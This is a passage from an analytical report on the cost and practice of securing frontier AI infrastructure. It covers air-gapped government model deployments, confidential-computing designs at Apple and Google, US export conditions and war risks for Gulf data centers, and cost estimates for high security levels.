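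The draft also leaves open which parts of ICD 705 apply. That depends on whether a company wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys, or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Protecting ideas is the larger task because researchers still know them when they leave the building.

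## Records of isolated systems in operation

No working data center uses either design yet. The closest evidence comes from the US government, which has had AI models on air-gapped networks since 2024, and from Apple and Google, which run large services inside trusted execution environments. New chips and models reached the government systems between a few months and 16 months after their commercial release. Certification and the providers' own priorities seem to explain much of that delay.

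### Commercial and government release dates

The table compares when five products were first released commercially with when they became available on a more isolated system. Of the three systems, only AWS GovCloud connects to the internet.

| Product | Commercial release | Arrival on the isolated system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 servers | First half of 2025 | May 2026, AWS GovCloud | 10–16 months |
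| B300 servers | About December 2025 | April 2026, AWS GovCloud | About 4 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, Azure Top Secret, for testing | Almost 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Early 2025, Azure Top Secret | 8–11 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | By August 2025, Los Alamos classified network | Under 5 months |

The B200 range is wide because insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025), published in July, dates the commercial launch only to "earlier this year". The B300's commercial date is also approximate, because it is the date on which StorageNewsletter's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) reported the release of AWS's GB300 systems, which use the same generation of GPU.

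AWS had a limited supply of new chips and sometimes put them in government regions before most commercial ones, so isolation doesn't explain the order in which they arrived. GovCloud's eastern region received the B300 in April 2026, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), and the older B200 in June (AWS, 2026). When the B300 arrived, Oregon was the only other region that offered it, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. A government customer could therefore rent a B300 before a commercial customer whose data had to stay in Virginia. The B200 was almost as scarce. When it reached GovCloud's western region, only three commercial regions were listed as offering it (AWS, 2026).

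Features can arrive later than hardware. AWS was already selling short-term GPU reservations in Ohio in March 2025. They reached GovCloud on June 12, 2026, according to AI Radar, a site that tracks AWS announcements. For at least 15 months, GovCloud customers who needed GPUs for only a few weeks could not reserve them this way.

### GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud

Microsoft put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg that this was the first time a major language model had run entirely apart from the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system.

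Eighteen months of work ending in May 2024 would have begun in November 2022, several months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, so the table's lag of almost 14 months understates how long the work took. But much of that work probably wouldn't need repeating for a second model, since the team said that it hadn't known how to do the job when it started, and a second model could reuse the same computers, network and procedures.

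The model then needed the government's approval. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, declined to predict a date because "the government has a say". Authorization for ordinary top-secret work came at least eight months later, in early 2025, and also covered 25 other Microsoft products. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* names GPT-4o as the model that agencies could now use. OpenAI had released GPT-4o to the public 11 days after GPT-4 went live in the top-secret cloud, which left the isolated system one model behind.

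A wait like this is expensive if the hardware has already been paid for. Suppose a cluster has a useful life of four years and can run only tests for the first eight months. It loses a sixth of its useful life, which lowers relative utilization to 0.83 and gives a cost multiplier of 1.2 before any other losses. Microsoft has not published how much hardware it set aside for GPT-4 during the wait.

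The isolated version had no access to current information on the web and missed the small, continual improvements that a provider makes to a connected service. Customers could still fine-tune the model and add their own data, according to Chappell. Manson calls the model static, meaning that it could read files but not learn from them or from the internet. This description overstates what isolation removed, because ordinary commercial models don't change their weights while answering questions either. Neither Manson nor DefenseScoop reports how Microsoft moved the weights into the cloud or who could repair the machines.

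### o3 at Los Alamos

The experience of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in New Mexico, is better documented. Its Venado supercomputer opened in April 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a CPU with a Hopper GPU. Venado ran unclassified science for about a year, but the laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025).

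In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. OpenAI expected to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" with Microsoft's help. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, Vox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model that OpenAI had released to the public a month earlier.

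Carrying weights by hand can be fast. A courier who delivers 5 terabytes in a day moves data at an average of about 460 megabits per second, more than 20 times the outbound limit in the earlier example of a 25-day theft. Most of the four months between the agreement and the delivery must have gone to other work, such as contracts and software preparation. OpenAI was still finishing the model for part of that time.

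Vox reports that Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on August 28 that the move had taken place "earlier this year". The laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Keating visited in January 2026 and mentions no later delivery.

Researchers from three weapons laboratories share the machine. They use the model from their desktop computers much as anyone else uses a chatbot, though the network has no connection to the internet. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming.

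The move mainly hurt other scientists. According to Vox, it cut off research projects still running on Venado, and this was a major reason for buying two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) named them as Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Isolation was only part of the reason for the purchase. Grider puts the life of a supercomputer at three to five years, so the laboratory would have needed new machines before long anyway, although it now needs one inside the isolated network and one outside it.

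Neither the laboratory nor Vox reports who repairs Venado or how long repairs take.

### Delays without an air gap

Some connected government services waited as long as the air-gapped ones. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) gives the approval dates for its OpenAI service. The connected version, in Azure Government, received FedRAMP High authorization in September 2024, though DefenseScoop gives the month as August. Approvals for the Secret and Top Secret clouds followed in early 2025, no more than about eight months later.

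GPT-4 was therefore already running behind an air gap several months before the connected service had this approval. Different agencies handled the approvals, and Microsoft may have chosen which application to prepare first, so the dates don't show exactly how much time the air gap added. They do show that most of the wait would have remained without it.

A more recent case involved no classified information. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform, which 3 million people use. In June, OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It launched on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). That was almost seven months after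 the announcement, though some of that time may have gone to OpenAI's own work adapting the product for the military.

The dates allow a rough division of the delays by cause:

| Delay | Length | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Building the first air-gapped GPT-4 service | 18 months | Isolation, including one-time work |
| From GPT-4 in testing to authorized top-secret use | At least 8 months | Certification |
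| From agreement to delivery of o3 at Los Alamos | About 4 months | Contracts, preparation and the model's own release date |
| From announcement to launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Almost 7 months | Security testing and adaptation |
| B200 servers in GovCloud | 10–16 months | Unclear; probably chip supply and AWS's priorities |

Once a service is authorized for government use, new models can be added much faster. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave government users access to GPT-5.6, then its latest model family, through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar plan for buildings, in which the two companies will run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers already accredited for secret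 work. That could save construction time, but the project has no operating record yet.

A frontier developer that isolated its own cluster might not need government certification unless a law or contract required it. Without that requirement, the lags in government clouds would be a poor guide to the developer's own delays. The 18 months Microsoft's team spent on engineering are more relevant, although a developer would know its own model and software better than that team knew the problem in 2022.

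### Debugging, logging and hardware at Apple and Google

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. Both are meant to keep users' data secret even from the company that runs the servers, so each company had to remove tools its engineers would normally rely on. The table draws on Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

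| Function | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | No remote shell | No shell and no emergency access to user data |
| Debugging | No interactive debugging or developer mode | Memory dumps after a crash stay inside by default |
| Logging | Only predefined and reviewed logs and metrics | No outbound log data by default; anonymous statistics only |
| New code | Signed in advance; no compiling on a running server | Signed and authorized in advance |
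| AI chips | Apple's own, until 2026 | Google's own, from the sixth generation onward |

If one prompt in a million crashed a server on an ordinary service, an engineer could log in, read the prompt and inspect the server's memory. At Apple or Google, the engineer would see little more than a count of crashes and would have to reproduce the fault on a test machine with invented prompts. Neither company has published how much longer such repairs take. Google says it still sends out frequent updates, so strict rules on code don't necessarily prevent regular updates.

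Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. At the data center, several teams check the server again while an outside observer watches. A technician who opened a server for repair would presumably have to repeat some of these checks. Apple also encrypts each request for only a subset of its servers, so a request cannot move to a free server outside that subset.

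Using its own chips eventually left Apple short of computing power. In March 2026, 9to5Mac's *Some Apple AI servers are reportedly sitting unused on warehouse shelves* summarized a report by The Information that the chips were too weak for the latest frontier models, that software updates were difficult and slow, and that Apple used only about 10% of the system's capacity on average. AppleInsider called the report inconsistent and noted that it relied on unnamed former employees. However, the chips could be too weak and the servers underused at the same time, because a server that cannot run the model customers want will sit idle.

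The 10% figure does not isolate the cost of security, because customers had used Apple's AI features less than the company expected, and Apple's teams ran separate infrastructure and could not use one another's spare servers. If a comparable ordinary service used 80% of its capacity, relative utilization would be 0.125 and the multiplier would be 8, but that multiplier would include the effects of low demand and fragmentation. Security may have made the fragmentation worse, since these servers run only software that Apple has approved for them, but the report describes the same problem across the company.

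In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, and NVIDIA specifies that the GPUs are Blackwells running in confidential computing (CC) mode. Apple regained access to faster chips two years after it introduced the service, but it needed extra safeguards to trust another company's machines. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It also requires security systems from at least two independent vendors to verify the software on any component that could leak user data. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, accepting somewhat weaker security at first so it could release a preview earlier.

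Apple's and Google's restrictions probably exceed what protecting weights alone would require. A developer concerned only with weight theft could keep more of its tools. It could store prompts and crash dumps inside the secure area and let cleared engineers read them there, which Apple and Google rule out.

### Why training is different

Almost everything in these records concerns models that had already finished training. Such a model suits an isolated system because it changes rarely and someone can carry in each new version. If a new model comes out every six months and delivery takes two extra days, users spend about 1% of their time waiting for an update.

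Training involves many small changes, and each often depends on the result of the last. The earlier example of a four-hour signing delay assumed that the first fix worked. If engineers needed five attempts to find the fault and security rules added a day to each, the idle time on 100,000 GPUs would cost $36 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Other work could fill some of that time, but only if it were already inside the boundary.

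Several of Apple's rules would make training impossible. Its servers delete a request's data after answering it and discard the encryption keys for their storage at every restart. But a training run must keep its weights and records of earlier changes for months, and engineers need detailed logs to tell a faulty chip from a mistake in the code.

Los Alamos is a partial counterexample, because its scientists run nuclear weapons simulations on closed computers. People can still change code on an isolated system if they, the data and the tools are all inside the boundary. Delays occur when something has to cross the boundary, or when a rule requires code to be reviewed and signed before it runs. An AI developer could therefore lose relatively little speed by moving a whole research team inside. However, the laboratory's Venado supercomputer has 2,560 GPUs, while frontier clusters have hundreds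 of thousands. The laboratory also has not published a comparison of how fast its researchers work on open and closed networks.

Of these cases, the fine-tuning that Microsoft allowed in its top-secret cloud is the closest to training a language model. Microsoft has not reported how many customers used it, how long the jobs took or how often they failed.

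## Security conditions on frontier data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere abroad

A developer that builds outside the United States has to meet governments' security conditions as well as its own. In the Gulf, the US government has made access to advanced chips depend on who uses them and how their owners protect them. It has published few details, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of these conditions directly, but they can estimate how high it could go before it outweighed the region's fast construction and cheap power. In one financial model, a six-month licensing delay or a 2% loss of revenue would outweigh those advantages in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The war with Iran could cost more than either.

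### Licenses, agreements and contracts

The export license is the strongest tool for imposing security conditions on data centers abroad. For many destinations, a seller of advanced AI chips needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. BIS can require guards, audits, customer checks or other precautions as a condition of the license. It has the most leverage before the chips are delivered, because afterward it can punish a violation or refuse to license the next shipment, but it can't easily get the hardware back.

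An agreement between governments can cover matters that a license does not, such as the host country's relations with China. A contract can give a US company control of a foreign site's logins, software and staff, and the company stays subject to US law. Microsoft combined these approaches in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 under a binding agreement with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

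In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system, the diffusion rule. It left close allies almost unrestricted, kept chips from China and other adversaries, and capped purchases by everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Large cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met security standards, but each could put no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one capped country. The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, covering the most advanced closed models.

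The 7% limit would have been a serious obstacle to today's Gulf plans. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate a 1-gigawatt site holds about 500,000 chips, so under the limit a company would have needed about 7 million chips worldwide to put one in the UAE.

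In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Older controls stayed in place. According to Mondaq, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed a year later that exporters still need a license to supply any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the data center is in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia.

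### Terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Two days after that announcement, the US and UAE presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the main public terms. G42 builds the campus, and several US companies help operate it. The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. They also promised to screen customers and prevent chip diversion. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI plans to use.

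The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this mandate vague and recommended publishing the requirements.

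Export terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia diverged in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which receives the most favorable export treatment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain still needs export licenses.

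The change lets individually approved buyers in the UAE get AI chips without a license, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). These buyers include G42, its affiliate Core42, and US companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, also qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Conventus Law advises that exporters still have to confirm that every end user has approval, check for sanctions and keep records.

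G42 and Core42 must also "become U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027, or lose their status, according to Skadden. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the date as April 6.

| Question | Public terms | Reported or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the Abu Dhabi campus? | G42, with several US companies | Division of duties undisclosed |
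| Who may use it? | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Screening rules undisclosed |
| How do the governments keep track of chips? | Approved buyers; a UAE promise to prevent diversion | Any inspections or location checks undisclosed |
| What must owners report? | G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements in 2025 | Contents undisclosed |
| Who may enter? | No known public rule | Undisclosed |
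| May frontier weights be there? | No known public rule | Undisclosed |
| What about China? | Licenses for companies with Chinese parents | UAE reportedly agreed to cut AI ties |

The missing rule on weights matters most for theft. A data center can't serve a model without a copy of its weights, so training in the United States and running only inference in Abu Dhabi would still put the weights in Abu Dhabi. The diffusion rule would have covered such transfers directly. Now it seems to be largely up to the developer whether to make them, unless the undisclosed conditions address this.

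License-free access also removes an opportunity for enforcement. BIS used to decide whether to grant each approval, but now it has to act only to remove a buyer from the list. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration. It is unclear whether the security requirements from G42's 2025 approval still apply to its license-free purchases.

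### The Gulf's advantage and the cost of each condition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over a 12-year life. Before accounting for the war, a UAE site was worth about 3.5% more than a US one, or roughly $350 million on a value of about $10 billion. A UAE site takes about 22 months to go from project approval to first operation, compared with 24 for a US site, partly because UAE officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first.

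Cheap power adds little to a site's value. In the model's baseline, electricity costs a US site less than 5% of its revenue. A 50% rise in the electricity price would lower the site's value by $221 million, so halving the price should raise it by about the same amount, or 2.2%. Supply may also tighten, because the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

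The table compares possible costs with the 3.5% advantage. The delay figures come from the model's US site, and the staffing and revenue figures are calculated from assumptions explained below.

| Burden on a 100-megawatt site | Approximate loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month wait for chips | 1.8% |
| Six-month wait for chips | 3.5% |
| 100 additional US staff | 1.7% |
| 2% less revenue | 3.4% |

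A licensing delay costs this much only if it holds up the opening. Construction in Abu Dhabi began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in the last quarter of 2026, so G42's approval came about a year before the site needed chips. But at Abilene's power use per chip, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would fill only about 70 megawatts. US companies can fill the rest with their own chips. Humain is in a harder position because its 2025 approval covers little more than 1% of the more than 6 gigawatts it plans in Saudi Arabia. If a three-month wait for a license left a finished 200-megawatt building there idle, the loss would be about $360 million.

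G42's deadline creates a similar risk. If its approval lapsed in April 2027, G42 would again need licenses for later phases, and lenders may charge more for a project whose chip supply depends on a change of corporate nationality.

The staffing estimate assumes that US vetting or control requires 20 positions staffed around the clock, which takes about 100 people. At $250,000 each, they cost $25 million a year, or about $170 million in today's money over 12 years at a 10% discount rate. Housing and hazard pay would add to the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some Middle Eastern developers have changed in-person work requirements because of the war, and that salaries may rise. The cost is a smaller share of a larger site's value, about 0.2% for a 1-gigawatt site if the same team could protect it.

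Revenue has a much larger effect. In the model, 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, or about 1.7% for each 1% of revenue. If lower revenue reduces value at the same rate, a 2% fall in revenue would cancel the UAE's advantage. That would happen if customers used 68.6% of the site's capacity instead of the 70% the model assumes.

Reserving the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers could cause such a drop if they didn't need all of it. While computing is scarce, though, these companies are probably the best customers available, so the reservation may cost nothing. A ban on frontier weights would cost more. If the site could run only older or open models and earned 10% less as a result, it would lose about 17% of its value. No public evidence shows how much less such a site would earn.

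### Iranian strikes in 2026

The war has made physical attack the most visible risk. Amazon confirmed that the March drone strikes damaged three of its sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fire suppression systems. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* calls the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Banking apps stopped working across the UAE, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

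A second attack is slightly less well confirmed. In July, satellite images showed damage at two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran announced that it had fired missiles at them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map showing the site's location, which was not publicly known at the time. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Reuters does not report any strike on the campus itself.

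In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. If a strike stops a site for six months, a 4% annual chance of a strike reduces expected revenue by 2%, enough to cancel the UAE's pre-war advantage. This rough estimate excludes the cost of destroyed chips, which would increase the loss, and any insurance payout, which would reduce it.

A strike could also weaken protection against theft. Firefighters, engineers and salvage crews would have to enter quickly, and few of them would have clearances. Operators would need a way to erase or secure the weights before letting these crews in.

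### Insurance, air defense and dispersal

Many commercial policies exclude armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. That implies a rate of about 0.26% before the war and 5% afterward, if both prices are for a year.

The table converts these rates to a price premium for a site with 100,000 GPUs. It assumes that the site costs $7 billion, including $5.6 billion of racks, and that its computing is worth $3 per GPU-hour, or $2.6 billion a year.

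| Annual insurance rate | Cost per year | Price premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26%, implied rate before the war | $18 million | 0.7% |
| 0.5%, the model's short-war scenario | $35 million | 1.3% |
| 1%, the model's prolonged-war scenario | $70 million | 2.7% |
| 5%, reported wartime price | $350 million | 13% |

The 13% figure is probably a peak. Insurers also offered less coverage, so an owner might not have been able to insure a whole site at that rate. Some broader measures of financial risk in the Gulf have since stabilized, although Iran and the United States exchanged new strikes shortly before Al-Eqtisadiah's report in September.

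Besides insurance, the model's war scenarios include construction delays and higher building costs. In a short war, shipping disruptions delay construction by six months and raise the cost of building everything except computing equipment by 10%. The UAE site then falls from 3.5% above the US one to 1.7% below it. In a prolonged war, with a one-year delay and a 20% increase in those building costs, it falls to 7.8% below. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain.

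Neither scenario includes the cost of redesigning the project to protect it from air attack. Reuters reported in September that the UAE would probably spread the campus across the country instead of building it on one site. Officials were also considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead with some modifications. G42 told Reuters that work was proceeding as planned. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

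Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that applies to the $30 billion first phase, the buildings and everything else cost roughly $6 billion. Security requirements that made them 50% more expensive would add about $3 billion, or 10% of the total. Air defense would be extra, and nobody has said publicly who would pay for it.

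Spreading computing across several sites limits how much one missile can destroy, but every extra site needs its own guards and secure rooms and gives thieves another copy of the weights to target. This approach suits inference better than large training runs, which would need fast, protected links between the sites.

### Whether the conditions are enough

US officials present the conditions as adequate, and Commerce says it will monitor compliance. G42 and Humain also have a strong incentive to comply as long as they want more chips. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the United States needs the Gulf in order to expand AI quickly, and the Gulf needs American technology to diversify its economies.

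Companies have mostly kept building. Khazna, the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, reported no drop in customer demand or confidence. Latitude Media puts Microsoft's commitment to AI infrastructure in the UAE at $15.2 billion, and Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Microsoft planned to open its Saudi cloud region in November 2026. Speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the fundamentals have not changed.

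These statements are better evidence of demand than of security. Khazna, Microsoft and the Gulf governments all have money at stake, and a company can find a site profitable even if a foreign intelligence service has access to it. However, Al-Eqtisadiah reports that OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other international Stargate sites. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told the paper that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf projects could become expensive buildings without servers.

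Critics disagree about which danger matters most. Senator Elizabeth Warren has focused on the diversion of technology to China and on conflicts of interest. She objected that Commerce had promised favorable license reviews to MGX, a UAE investment firm. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which has ties to President Trump's family. If political interests influence enforcement, even strict written conditions may offer little protection.

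Brookings is more concerned with the host state. Local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and a country with many US data centers could use them as leverage in a dispute. Technical protections only partly address these risks. Commercial GPU encryption isn't designed to stop physical attacks, and the host state controls the land, the power supply and the surrounding security forces. US staff could normally restrict who enters, but probably not if the host government sent troops.

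Brookings also argues that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. Air defenses and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not stop a long series of cheap drone attacks or protect the power supply. Customer screening and chip tracking do not reduce this risk. US sites are much farther from Iran, but experts told Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that even these sites are not completely safe.

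Part of the dispute is hard to settle because the conditions are secret and no agreed standard exists to compare them with. IAPS recommends a security standard specifically for AI data centers, which governments could write into export requirements. A license could then require a site to meet SL3, for example, and both the developer and its critics could estimate the cost.

### Sites in allied countries

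Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that France and the UAE are pursuing a joint AI data center venture worth more than $30 billion, with backing from MGX. Ordinary French buyers don't need a US license for the chips, so they avoid the delay and conditions that come with one. The US government therefore has less say over who may enter a French site than it could have had in Abu Dhabi. To control access there, it would have to rely on French law, an agreement with France, or a US operator's own rules.

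The main drawback of building in allied countries is delay, though France has set aside sites to speed up approvals. Building takes two to three years in most countries in the model. It takes about 34 months in the United Kingdom, a year longer than in the UAE, and 42 months in Germany. The model estimates that an 18-month delay lowers a US site's value by almost 9%. Germany's slow construction therefore lowers a site's value about as much as a prolonged war would in the UAE.

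Some countries avoid much of this trade-off. Finland, Canada and India rank close behind the United States in the model, and all three would overtake it if US projects took a year longer. But averages can mislead. The British company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to starting a 100-megawatt data center, while OpenAI powered up the first phase of Abilene in 13 months. Finland also has a long border with Russia, so a developer that moved there to get away from a different hostile state would still be close to one.

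## Cost models of security overhead as a share of compute spending

By a rough estimate, strong security raises the cost of useful computing by 8% in a favorable case, 32% in a middle case and 127% in a bad one. The range is wide because nobody has published an itemized price for SL4 or SL5, and because the two most important inputs, idle hardware and encryption, depend on how a developer organizes its work. Walls and guards add less, because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center. The estimate excludes delay and lost research speed, which could cost more than all the included items combined.

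### The annual cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that a typical US data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and operated by one of the largest cloud companies, costs about $8.5 billion a year. To combine purchases with running costs, it converts each purchase into an annual charge that covers wear and the cost of capital. The charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings, which last longer.

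Electricity can be calculated from the model's inputs. Cooling and other losses raise consumption by 14%, the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and a megawatt-hour costs $83.40:

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 = about $590 million a year

CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) estimates the building's capital cost at about $12 million per megawatt. The staff figure is based on an assumed 500 people at $100,000 each.

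| Component | Annual cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networking and smaller items | $6.3 billion | 74% |
| Building, including power and cooling equipment | $1.56 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Ordinary site staff | $0.05 billion | 0.6% |

The first row is the $8.5 billion minus the other three rows, so it also includes maintenance, taxes and land. Newer hardware has a similar split. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, a site with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Using Epoch AI's annual charges, the racks are 71% of the annual cost, the rest of the construction is 17% and electricity is 12%.

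Shares of the purchase price can overstate the building's importance, because the chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than the building does. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of a data center's capital spending. If these systems last as long as the building, they account for only about a fifth of the annual capital cost.

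Most of the building row pays for power and cooling equipment, which security changes relatively little. Suppose the shell (the walls, roof, floors and doors) accounts for 5% of the site's annual cost. Then:

increase in annual cost = shell's share × increase in the shell's price

Doubling the shell's price adds 5% to the annual cost, and raising it by half adds 2.5%. Even doubling the price of the entire building, including its generators and chillers, would add only 18%. Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* gives a much smaller increase for advanced security of up to 5% of construction costs, which would add up to 0.9% to the annual cost. Guidepost is a security consultancy, so it has some reason to make protection look affordable.

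These shares also depend on how long the chips last. If the computing equipment lasts three years, Epoch AI's annual total rises to about $13 billion and the building's share would be 12%. If it lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 billion and the building's share would be 22%.

### Developers' spending

Anthropic's rent for the Colossus 1 data center is $15 billion a year, so each percentage point of security overhead would cost $150 million a year. At Epoch AI's rate, OpenAI's 200-megawatt site in Abilene, Texas, costs at least $1.7 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

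Spending on individual models is smaller but growing fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The paper estimates the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3–5 billion, less than the $5.6 billion that MIRI's rack price implied for the racks alone.

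As compute spending grows, one-time security work takes up a smaller share of it. If a developer spends $300 million designing a secure training system, that is 30% of the cost of a $1 billion run but less than 9% of the cost of a $3.5 billion run a year later. The share spent on encryption and idle hardware does not fall in this way, because their cost rises with the number of chips.

### Published estimates for SL4 and SL5

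No public estimate covers the whole cost of SL4 or SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", but gave no figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hardware, software, personnel and facilities as needing substantial investment, also without a total. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the SL5 Task Force, gives a target of 3–6 months for switching to SL5, but no budget.

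The closest thing to a total comes from Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that building full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but does not give a method, a breakdown or the size of the facilities. The sum seems to be the full price of the facilities, not just the extra cost of securing them. An ordinary 1-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin chips would already cost up to $47 billion, so most of the money might go to computers that a developer would buy anyway.

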